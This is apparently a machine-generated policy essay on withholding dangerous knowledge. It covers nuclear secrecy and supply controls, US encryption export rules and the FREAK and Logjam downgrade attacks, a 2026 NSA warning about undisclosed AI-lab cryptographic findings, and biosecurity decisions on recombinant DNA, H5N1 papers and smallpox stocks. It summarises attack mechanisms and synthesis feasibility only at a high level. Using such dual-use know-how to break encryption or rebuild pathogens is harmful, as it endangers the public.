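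The dispute over Iran also shows that the inspected country bears the risk when others take military action to enforce the rules. The IAEA's governing board had made a serious finding that Iran was in breach of its inspection agreement. The United States and Israel then attacked Iranian facilities that were under IAEA safeguards. The United States is a recognised weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel has never joined it. Neither has a comparable agreement that opens its own weapons programme to inspection.

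### A bomb from the public library

Knowledge of bomb design was hard to withhold. In 1964, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore hired physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb without secret information. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) names the three participants as Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden. Within three years they had designed what the laboratory called a "credible nuclear weapon", according to the National Security Archive.

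The experiment is strong evidence that secrecy about basic bomb design no longer gave much protection by the mid-1960s. It is weaker evidence that the physicists could have built the bomb. They had no plutonium, and when they wanted to test a component, they described the test on paper and the laboratory sent back the results. A government would have to make the plutonium and run the tests itself. The experiment also doesn't show that secrecy was useless for hydrogen bombs and small missile warheads, which are much harder to design. In 1979, the US government still considered hydrogen bomb design worth protecting and sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about it.

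Far fewer countries got the bomb than people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine: the five states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which left the treaty in 2003. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them, and three former Soviet republics gave up the ones they inherited.

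Controls probably explain only part of the difference. Kennedy was describing what might happen if his arms-control efforts failed, so his number was partly an argument for those efforts. Many governments also never wanted a bomb, or dropped the idea because an ally promised to protect them or threatened to withdraw that protection. Supply controls probably helped by making a bomb slower and more expensive to build, which gave these other pressures time to work. Nobody has managed to measure the effect of the controls separately.

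### Which kinds of help spread weapons?

Political scientists have compared states that received nuclear help with states that did not. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, concluded that "sensitive" help is an important cause of proliferation. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, he uses the term for help with weapon design, weapons-grade material or the plants that make it. His example in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) is France, which gave Israel such help from 1959 to 1965. Most observers believe Israel had built its first weapon by 1967.

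Matthew Fuhrmann argues that ordinary civilian nuclear help is dangerous too. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, he found that countries that receive more of it are on average more likely to seek the bomb and to get it. Civilian programmes train engineers and supply equipment that a later government can turn to military use. The reactor Canada supplied to India fits his argument. Fuhrmann claims only that the help raises the chance of a bomb, and most countries with civilian reactors never tried to build one.

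The two findings imply different restrictions. If Kroenig is right, suppliers can sell power reactors under inspection and withhold only enrichment, reprocessing and weapon designs. This milder restriction keeps most of the treaty's promise of civilian technology. If Fuhrmann is right, keeping that promise spreads weapons, and suppliers can reduce the danger only by breaking it or by inspecting more strictly.

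Neither study is an experiment. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors, so the ambition may sometimes lead to civilian help rather than result from it. Kroenig's result has the same problem, since France helped a country that already wanted what it was offering. The safest reading is that enrichment and reprocessing deserve the strictest control, because they directly supply the material for a bomb. It is less clear how much danger the rest of the civilian trade adds.

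### Did controlling materials do more than controlling knowledge?

People without access to secret research could very probably work out how to design a nuclear weapon. Three beginners were able to do a version of this work twenty years after the wartime American project, but library books could not have enabled them to produce the fissile material. The wartime project spent more than four fifths of its money on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made this material, and only about 4% at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb.

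The claim is weaker for knowledge of how to make fissile material. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for enrichment centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan, where they became the basis of its uranium programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Those designs were worth keeping secret, but secrecy failed. Still, a country with the designs also needs experienced engineers and precision factories. Libya bought a weapon design and thousands of parts as well, but it gave up in 2003 without having enriched enough uranium for a bomb.

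Kroenig's statistics cannot settle this question, because his definition of sensitive help groups weapon designs with nuclear material and plants. A state that received all three would support his argument whichever of them made the difference.

### What made control workable

Fissile material is scarce because none occurs naturally in a form ready for a weapon. A country that has uranium ore, which Groves tried to monopolise, still needs years of industrial work to turn it into weapons material. Suppliers can therefore slow a programme by refusing to sell a few specialised items, and other governments have time to notice and respond.

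The first enrichment plants were also hard to hide because they covered many acres and used enormous amounts of electricity. Centrifuge plants are much smaller and easier to hide. Iran hid one inside a mountain at Fordow, where Western intelligence agencies found it.

Inspection worked because nuclear material can be weighed. IAEA inspectors compare a plant's records with the material there, and use seals and cameras to watch it between visits. They can do this without learning or revealing how to design a bomb. But they can only measure material they know about. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, and the agency afterwards obtained wider powers to look for undeclared work.

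These features protected people, but they also preserved the advantage of the states that had the bomb. The five had built their plants before the treaty, and plutonium lasts for thousands of years, so controls on new production did not take away what they already had. Abolishing the controls would leave their arsenals intact and make it easier for other states to build weapons. States without the bomb therefore have good reason to keep the inspections, even while they object to the privilege. Their best remedy is to extend the same checks to the five, starting with a verified halt to the production of material for weapons. In 1993 the United Nations General Assembly called for a treaty requiring such a halt, but governments have still not negotiated one.

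## Did restrictions on strong encryption make the public safer?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Unlike uranium enrichment, which takes a factory, a cipher is a set of instructions that anyone with a computer can copy and follow. From the 1970s until 2000, the US government tried to let people have encryption that would keep out ordinary criminals but not its own agencies.

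### The secret history of a public standard

In the early 1970s, the National Bureau of Standards wanted a cipher that banks and government offices could use for unclassified data. IBM submitted one, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, evaluated it. In 1977 the cipher became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

A DES key is 56 bits (ones and zeros) long, so there are 2^56 possible keys, about 72 quadrillion. Each additional bit would have doubled that number, and an earlier IBM cipher had used 128. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford argued in 1977 that 56 bits were too few. They described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, that could try every key in about 20 hours. They thought it would cost $20 million, too much for a thief but affordable for an intelligence agency.

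Critics also distrusted the S-boxes, eight tables that DES uses to replace small groups of bits with others. IBM and the NSA would not explain how the designers had chosen the tables, and some people suspected a hidden weakness that only the NSA could exploit.

The reason for the design of the S-boxes in DES became public in the 1990s. Two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a method called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the scrambled results. If some differences between the results appear more often than chance would predict, the attacker can use them to work out parts of the key. The method broke several other ciphers easily but was nearly useless against DES in practice, because the attacker would need about 2^47 chosen messages. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, revealed in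 1994 that his team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept quiet because the same attack worked against many other ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage if they had published it.

The NSA weakened the key, however. According to a declassified internal NSA history, the agency helped strengthen the S-boxes but also tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. The critics were right about the key, whose strength they could calculate from its public length, but wrong about the S-boxes, which they could not judge without knowing the secret attack.

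Keeping differential cryptanalysis secret protected people who used vulnerable ciphers, as long as nobody else discovered the method. It also left designers to repeat mistakes that the NSA knew how to avoid. In 1987, Japanese engineers published a cipher called FEAL that turned out to be very weak against the method.

### Weaker keys for foreigners

American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. From 1992 the government quickly approved exports of ordinary software with 40-bit keys. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. Many Americans ended up with the weak version because it was easier to get. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted by the export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger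 computers.

The table shows how much key length affects the time needed to try every key. It assumes a machine that tests 90 billion keys a second, the speed of one that broke DES in 1998. On average, a search finds the key in half the time listed.

| Key length | Who used or proposed it | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Exported browsers | 12 seconds |
| 48 bits | The NSA's proposal for DES | 52 minutes |
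| 56 bits | DES | 9 days |
| 64 bits | IBM's earlier plan for DES | 6.5 years |
| 80 bits | The Clipper chip | About 430,000 years |
| 128 bits | American browsers | About 10^20 years |

The Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993, was meant to give people strong encryption while still letting the police listen. It was designed for telephones and used Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher. Every chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect the two halves, decrypt the block and listen.

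The government let five outside experts examine Skipjack, and in 1993 they reported no significant risk that anyone would break it. But in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a weakness in the system around the cipher. The receiving chip checked the block of data with a code of only 16 bits, so someone who tried about 65,000 forged blocks could expect to find one that the chip accepted. The police could not use a forged block, so a patient criminal could use the chip's strong encryption and still keep them from decrypting his calls. Few people bought Clipper telephones, and foreign customers had no reason to want a telephone whose keys the American government held.

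### The case for listening in

The police have a stronger argument for restricting encryption than Clipper's failure suggests. A court can order a search of any house or safe if there is good reason to suspect a crime. In the United States, police need a judge's approval for a wiretap and must usually show that other methods have failed or would be too dangerous. If every telephone had unbreakable encryption, police could not understand the calls even with a wiretap order. This would harm innocent people, such as a kidnapped child or the next victim of a fraud.

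This argument doesn't require a restriction to stop every criminal. A skilled criminal can write his own encryption software, but most people, including most criminals, use whatever came with the telephone. A rule that keeps strong encryption out of ordinary products can preserve most wiretaps even if anyone can find a cipher in a library. The same reasoning applies to export controls, since the NSA could read more foreign messages while weak encryption was the default abroad. The public evidence will understate the benefit because the agencies can't publish their successes without warning the people they are listening to.

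Later wiretap figures support the point about defaults. In 2000, the first year American courts counted encryption in their annual wiretap reports, investigators encountered it in 22 cases and obtained the plain text in all of them. In 2019, after encryption had become standard on phones and in messaging apps, they encountered it in several hundred of about 3,200 wiretaps, and in most of those cases they could not read what they had intercepted. The FBI did lose access as it had feared, but roughly two decades later than it had warned.

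Police have found other ways to read encrypted messages. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators hacked EncroChat, an encrypted telephone service popular with drug traffickers, and read millions of messages. Hacking is only a partial substitute for a wiretap, because it is slower and more expensive and will not work for every local police force.

Building a way in for the police also creates a serious danger that someone else may use it. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies, and according to press reports the hackers had reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Federal officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging apps. The wiretaps that police access preserves therefore have to be weighed against the crimes and espionage it makes possible, though the breach doesn't show that every such system must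 fail.

### How the controls ended

The National Research Council, an arm of the American scientific academies, weighed the arguments for and against restrictions in its 1996 report *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had security clearances and heard classified briefings. They concluded that this material was not essential to the main policy questions, and that wider use of encryption would on balance do more good than harm. The committee accepted that export controls had helped intelligence agencies, and wanted to relax them gradually while keeping some. It also opposed any law against domestic encryption, and thought the government should try escrow systems like Clipper internally before pressing others to use them.

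The committee's judgment is some of the best evidence in the dispute because the members had access to classified files and could check the claim that outsiders would think differently if they knew the secrets. It is not conclusive, because the committee had to forecast crimes and foreign threats, and seeing classified files does not make people good at forecasting.

Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish it online. He sued in 1995. A federal judge held that source code, the text a programmer writes, is speech under the First Amendment, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. Officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security, they had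 no firm deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The rules also let anyone export source code printed in a book but restricted the same code on a disk, although people abroad could scan the book, as supporters of the encryption program PGP did in 1997. The appeals court then agreed to rehear the Bernstein case, which voided the ruling, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

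In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, showed how weak DES had become. It spent less than $250,000 on a machine with more than 1,800 custom chips, which found a DES key in 56 hours after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. In March, a senior Justice Department official had pointed out that breaking one DES message had taken 14,000 ordinary computers four months. That experiment was real, but general-purpose computers are a poor guide to what a purpose-built machine can do, as Diffie and Hellman had explained in 1977.

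By then the controls were also losing their effect. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so a foreign customer who wanted strong encryption could often buy it elsewhere. In January 2000 the government let companies export encryption of any strength to most customers after a single technical review, but kept restrictions on sales to foreign governments and to countries under sanctions. Later that year it chose a Belgian design to succeed DES, after a public competition in which cryptographers had tried to break one another's designs.

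### The weak keys that stayed behind

The weak encryption outlasted the rule. Many websites kept the export option so that old foreign browsers could still connect, and engineers copied the code into new software long after anyone needed it. In 2015 researchers found two ways to exploit it.

In the first attack, FREAK, someone sits between a browser and a website and alters the browser's opening message to make it request an export-grade key. The website sends a 512-bit RSA key, which the browser accepts because of a programming error. RSA's security depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a large number in the key. (RSA keys must be much longer than DES keys because there are faster ways to break them than trying every key.) An attacker could find the primes of a 512-bit key for about $100 in rented computer time and then read or alter the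 traffic. Many websites reused the same weak key for a long time, so one calculation could cover many visits. The NSA's own public website was among those that still offered export keys.

The second attack, Logjam, uses the same trick against Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret over a public line. The researchers needed about a week to prepare for one 512-bit prime number, after which they could break individual connections that used it in a minute or two. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable, and a large share of the vulnerable sites used the same prime, so one round of preparation worked against many sites.

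Nobody has shown that criminals used FREAK or Logjam before companies fixed them, so the damage may have been small. The companies share the blame, since the government did not require them to keep weak keys after 2000. Still, officials in the 1990s meant to weaken foreigners' security temporarily, and the same weak keys put Americans at risk fifteen years after the policy ended.

On balance, the restrictions probably did not make the public safer, at least after the mid-1990s. The agencies gained intelligence of unknown value for several years, while banks, companies and private users had weaker protection than they could have had. The NRC committee's judgment is the main reason to think the secret benefits did not outweigh this harm. The export rules did poorly on two of the six tests. The exemption for books and the supply of foreign products reduced their effect, and Bernstein had no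 right to challenge a refusal until he sued.

### New findings under seal

On 2 December 2026, the NSA announced that AI companies had privately told the government of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the agency urged operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand the quantum computers now under development. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the agency calling the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". But in a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. CNA (2026) reported that the White House repeated this assessment the next day.

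Late that night, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle urged organisations to migrate to advanced encryption "as soon as possible". Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something", that it was a big deal, and that he could not yet give all the details. In *US tech firms urge shift to advanced encryption 'as soon as possible'*, Reuters could not reconcile the joint statement with these warnings.

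The statements could all be true. Spies record encrypted messages now, hoping to read them later, so an attack that becomes practical in five years already threatens information that must stay secret for ten. Or the attack might be practical soon but affect only a few systems. These possibilities call for different precautions, and the public can't tell which is true. Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms.

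*NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises reports in the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times* that trace the warning to unpublished results from OpenAI and Anthropic. Two unnamed sources said that RSA with 2,048-bit keys, which protects much online banking, was not broken. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said on the record that the discovery was new and sound and affected other algorithms in use, but that he saw no immediate danger.

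The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda suspects 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography, another common way to exchange keys and sign messages. His suspicion fits what is known but has little support yet. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA told operators to remove several methods common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, and allowed 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. But the agency did not describe any of the removed methods as broken, and it had a separate reason to remove them, since it had never approved them for such networks.

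### The lattice papers are a different matter

Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems about grids with hundreds of dimensions. Two of the main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use it. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* quotes an American official who said that the warning concerned a different discovery from those in the papers.

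One of the papers describes a way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind both standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is an independent panel of cryptographers. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations against even the smallest versions of the standards, vastly more than older attacks that are already infeasible. It becomes more competitive with the older attacks only as one dimension of the lattice grows, but the standards keep that dimension at 256 and add more components to increase security. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in lattices with this kind of regular structure, while the other three papers raised its confidence in lattices without it.

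This was a fairly good way to handle a worrying result. Anthropic gave it to several outside experts on 16 November and published it two weeks later, so anyone could check the mathematics and the company's claim that it was harmless. But even two weeks of partial silence caused trouble. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* describes rumours that an AI company had broken RSA. Elon Musk repeated them, and Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into them. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, said publicly that the result did not concern RSA, and later asked why it had been left to people like him to reassure everyone. Anthropic could have said the same thing without helping attackers.

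The government and the companies want everyone to adopt standards that include ML-KEM and ML-DSA, just after Anthropic lost some confidence in the mathematics behind them. CIRG still recommends going ahead, because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far less effort. It also favours hybrids, which combine two kinds of encryption so that an attacker has to break both. This is sensible, but someone who chooses a hybrid now does not know whether the undisclosed discovery has already weakened the older half.

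### What would justify the silence

The best argument for silence is that a repair is under way. A company can often fix a software flaw in weeks, but replacing a cipher means changing browsers, bank terminals, satellites and other equipment all over the world, which nobody can do quickly. If the companies published a practical attack now, criminals could use it against everyone who had not finished. Cornelißen reports, for example, that Cloudflare has moved up its deadline for completing the change, from 2029 to the end of 2027. It had planned to replace encryption first and digital signatures later, but is now doing both at once.

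This justifies withholding the method more clearly than withholding the names of the affected algorithms. An organisation with thousands of systems needs to know which to replace first, and the companies that received briefings can plan better than those that have only been told to hurry. But naming an algorithm would show every rival laboratory where to look, and an AI model may need little more than that hint to find the same weakness. If several other companies could soon repeat the discovery, withholding the names would delay them little, and the names should come out early. The case for withholding them is stronger if the discovery took a rare model or a great deal of luck.

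Second, there should be a date for disclosure. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) reports Prince saying that researchers had given the industry time to act before any techniques became public, which suggests that they mean to publish eventually. But no date has been announced. Models of how long to delay disclosure need an estimate of how soon someone else will find the flaw, and here only insiders could make that estimate. They could still promise to review the decision every few months and to publish early if the secret leaks.

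A disclosure date matters more because the NSA both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones. An attack that Americans must defend against may also let the agency read foreign messages, including ones it recorded years ago. The longer the attack stays secret, the more useful it is for spying, even after most Americans are safe. With differential cryptanalysis, the silence lasted about sixteen years and ended only because outsiders discovered the attack. The present case is better in one important respect, because the NSA has told people to strengthen their encryption and has not pushed them towards short keys.

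Third, outside reviewers should see the evidence. Whitehouse's confirmation helps, but his centre belongs to GCHQ, the British agency that also intercepts foreign communications. CIRG would be more independent. Its 21 members formed the group to advise on how to disclose a break, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*, but its public assessment covers only the lattice papers. Reviewers can also be right about what they examined and miss a related flaw, as the Clipper review showed, so they would need to see how real products use the affected algorithms.

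According to the *New York Times*, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies have confirmed or denied this. Such a request would be understandable, because hackers could steal the companies' findings. But a pause would also stop the companies from finding weaknesses that others may find later, and it would put the NSA close to whatever research remained. CIRG has urged AI companies to do nearly the opposite and tell cryptographers what they tried, which systems withstood the attempts and how much effort they spent. A short pause while the companies improve their security would be easier to defend than an indefinite one.

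It is still unknown which algorithms are affected, what an attack would cost, whether it would need a quantum computer, and whether any other government or company has found the weakness. No one has said whether the NSA already knew about the weakness when the companies reported it.

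## Who should decide when biological knowledge or know-how is held back?

The agency and the companies that know about the new encryption weakness also decide what others may learn about it. Biologists and governments have tried other arrangements, and some of the people in control had much more to gain from it than others. Scientists set limits on their own experiments in 1975, and in 2011 an American advisory board tried to keep details out of two papers on bird flu. Two governments hold the last official stocks of smallpox virus. Drug companies and rich countries have largely decided who can make new vaccines.

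### Scientists restrict themselves

In the early 1970s, biologists learnt to make recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different species, and to grow it in bacteria. One worry was that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974, the American biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. The following February, biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss how to resume them. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) puts the attendance at 140 to 150, mostly leading molecular biologists, with a few lawyers, physicians, journalists and government officials.

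*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment to match the estimated risk of each experiment. They ranged from ordinary hygiene, such as wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench, to working behind air locks, showering on the way out and using organisms that could grow only in the laboratory. The organisers asked scientists to postpone a few experiments altogether, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They admitted that they knew little about the risks they were rating, and recommended reassessing them continually.

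The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, issued rules for its grantees in June 1976 and relaxed them in December 1978. The new version suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) traces much of the pressure for the change to the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of scientists. By then, scientists largely agreed that the usual laboratory strain of bacteria was safe, and a workshop of virologists had concluded that putting a virus's DNA into such bacteria was no riskier than handling the virus itself. In an EMBO experiment with a mouse virus, none of the combinations tested was as infective as the virus's own DNA. That is good evidence for the weaker rules, but the results came after NIH had adopted them.

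Competition also helped to loosen the rules. At an NIH hearing in December 1977, a British scientist pointed out that Europeans were already doing studies that the American rules still barred. Three years earlier, some Europeans had feared that the Americans were creating a "closed shop", in which they would go on exploring their early results while everyone else observed the pause. The fear was understandable, but the pause applied to Americans too, and the participants at Asilomar agreed to make the safer bacteria freely available to all interested researchers, which they would hardly have done if they had wanted a monopoly.

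The more lasting complaint about the Asilomar meeting is that the public was absent. Senator Edward Kennedy said that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy*, which quotes him, adds that the recommendations came from those who stood to gain most from permissive rules, and that the organisers had left ethics and deliberate misuse off the agenda. In the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, the policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy objects that the meeting reinforced the ideas that only scientists should guide such rules and that physical risks matter most. Farmers and governments later fought over patents on modified crops, an issue nobody at Asilomar had tried to settle.

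Both criticisms are fair, but the scientists' interest was different from that of Celgene, the company that kept thalidomide samples from a competitor. The scientists wanted to get on with their experiments, so any bias would probably have made the rules too weak. Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, provide a rough check on whether it did. *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes how the city council took up the research as a matter of public health in 1976. The council paused the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of residents, none of whom did such research. After months of hearings, which gave opponents a chance to be heard, the panel let the work go ahead with some extra safeguards. People with nothing to gain from the research had reached much the same conclusion as the scientists.

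### An advisory board and two bird flu papers

By 2011, the bird flu H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. That year, two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets as a model for flu in humans. The results were important because nobody had known whether the virus could adapt to spread among mammals, but the papers might also have helped someone start a pandemic.

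The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the American government on research that others could misuse. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the work, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal authority over publication and reviewed the papers because officials had asked it to. In January 2012, the two teams and other flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, which they later extended to a year.

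In February, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 experts to discuss the papers. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that they included Fouchier and Kawaoka, the two lead researchers, and representatives of the NIH institute that had paid for the studies. UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012) explained that the group preferred to publish everything later rather than part of it at once. Nobody understood the experiments better than Fouchier and Kawaoka, so WHO had good reason to question them. But they also had a strong interest in publication, and it would have been better to question them without including them in the group that made the decision.

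The advisory board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of the papers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some corrections. The majority thought the papers did not describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, and that the findings might help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The dissenters thought Fouchier's virus probably did combine both properties. They also doubted the benefit, because natural viruses might evolve differently and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a pandemic strain before it spread.

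The board deserves credit for publishing the dissent alongside the decision. Outsiders could see that the members disagreed about facts as well as values, but they could not judge the facts themselves because the board had also received a classified briefing and unpublished data.

The reversal is weaker evidence that the details were harmless than it first appears. In *One Study, Two Paths*, Ken Berns, a board member, said redaction had proved unworkable because there was no good international mechanism for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. The board's chair had said that it never meant to keep the details from people with a legitimate need, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. But somebody would have had to choose those people, in countries that do not all trust each other, and answer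 for any leak. A company that offers an AI model for biology only to approved researchers must likewise choose who gets access and answer for leaks. Without a system for limited sharing, the board's milder proposal could not work, so its members had to choose between showing the details to everyone and hiding them from the health officials who might use them.

The board's independence was also in question, because NIH had funded both studies and provided the board's staff. Michael Osterholm, a member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to NIH that the agenda for the March meeting had been designed to produce the result it did. The six dissenting votes suggest that members could still decide for themselves, but a funder with a stake in the research shouldn't choose what its reviewers hear.

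American officials later moved the decision to before the experiment takes place. A 2013 framework for H5N1 research required approval from above the funding agency, which Epstein says was meant to reduce conflicts of interest. Researchers also had to show that no safer method could answer the same question. In July 2026 the government replaced its later policies with a stricter one. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), it forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes work that makes a microbe more harmful or transmissible. An independent body must review proposals that might fall under the ban. This is a better separation than in 2012 if the body really is independent. Stopping an experiment also avoids having to decide who may read the results, but it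 withholds the possible benefits from everybody.

### Two governments keep the smallpox virus

Smallpox killed about three in ten people it infected. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. The next year a medical photographer died in Birmingham, England, after the virus escaped from a university laboratory, and other laboratories came under pressure to give up their samples. By the mid-1980s, only two official stocks remained, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Russia later moved its stock to a laboratory in Siberia.

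WHO's member states planned to destroy both stocks of live smallpox virus by the end of 1993, then by June 1999, then by 2002. They postponed it each time, and have had no fixed date since 2002. The United States and Russia said that scientists needed the live virus to develop drugs, vaccines and tests in case smallpox returned. This was partly true, since researchers used it to check tecovirimat, a smallpox drug that American regulators approved in 2018. But by 2013, most of WHO's advisory committee thought that live virus was no longer needed for new vaccines and tests, though they still saw a use for it in developing drugs.

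The holders also argue that someone may have a secret stock of the virus. No amount of research can rule this out, so the argument could justify keeping the virus forever. Still, there is some basis for the worry. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had produced smallpox as a weapon even after the disease was gone. If he was right, one of the two official custodians had been the greatest danger. The other, the United States, did not know everything it had. Epstein mentions that in 2014 staff at an American government laboratory found vials of smallpox virus that their predecessors should have removed or destroyed 35 years earlier.

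WHO inspects the American and Russian laboratories that hold smallpox virus, and its committee reviews their research, which is more outside scrutiny than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states must accept. But WHO's member states can't make either government destroy its stock. Countries that suffered from smallpox more recently than the United States or Russia had reason to resent this, since they run much of the risk from an escape but have no control over the stocks.

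In 2018, Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans published a paper in *PLOS ONE* describing how they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is not known to threaten people, from manufactured DNA. The smallpox genome had been public since the 1990s, so the paper implied that a skilled team could eventually rebuild smallpox too. Holding the only stocks of smallpox became less of an advantage to both governments, and destroying those stocks would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone. Supporters of keeping the virus took this as a reason to continue work on treatments. Opponents replied that if scientists can rebuild it in an emergency, nobody needs to store it now. I find the opponents' argument somewhat stronger, although it depends on how quickly scientists could rebuild the virus.

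Protection now depends more on the companies that make DNA. They can refuse orders that match dangerous viruses, and WHO forbids anyone to synthesise the full smallpox genome. As with uranium enrichment, it makes sense to control a necessary step that only some suppliers can perform. The decision to publish the horsepox paper was made much less formally than the decisions about the smallpox stocks. The journal's own committee approved it, and no government had to agree. The researchers had support from Tonix, a company run by Lederman that hoped to sell a horsepox-based vaccine. Critics thought the commercial benefit was too small to justify showing others how to synthesise the virus.

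### Indonesia keeps its flu samples

For decades, countries had sent flu samples to a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, which passed suitable viruses to vaccine makers. By early 2007 Indonesia had more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country. When its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learnt that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian sample, she stopped sending samples. Indonesians probably could not have afforded the vaccine, and in a pandemic rich countries would have bought most of the supply.

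Supari's complaint was justified, but withholding samples also endangered people outside Indonesia, because scientists could not tell whether the virus was becoming able to spread between humans. She later added a safety rationale, suggesting in a 2008 book that the United States might turn the samples into biological weapons. She offered no good evidence for this claim, and the case for sharing vaccines more fairly did not depend on it.

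WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011, after four years of negotiation. Countries promise to share flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. A manufacturer that receives them signs a contract with WHO, in which it may promise, for example, to donate a tenth of its pandemic vaccine or reserve a tenth at affordable prices. Companies that use the virus-sharing network also pay about half of its running costs. The terms are settled before an outbreak, when a government has less reason to withhold samples as leverage. But the framework mainly covers physical samples, and modern vaccine makers can often start from a genetic sequence instead.

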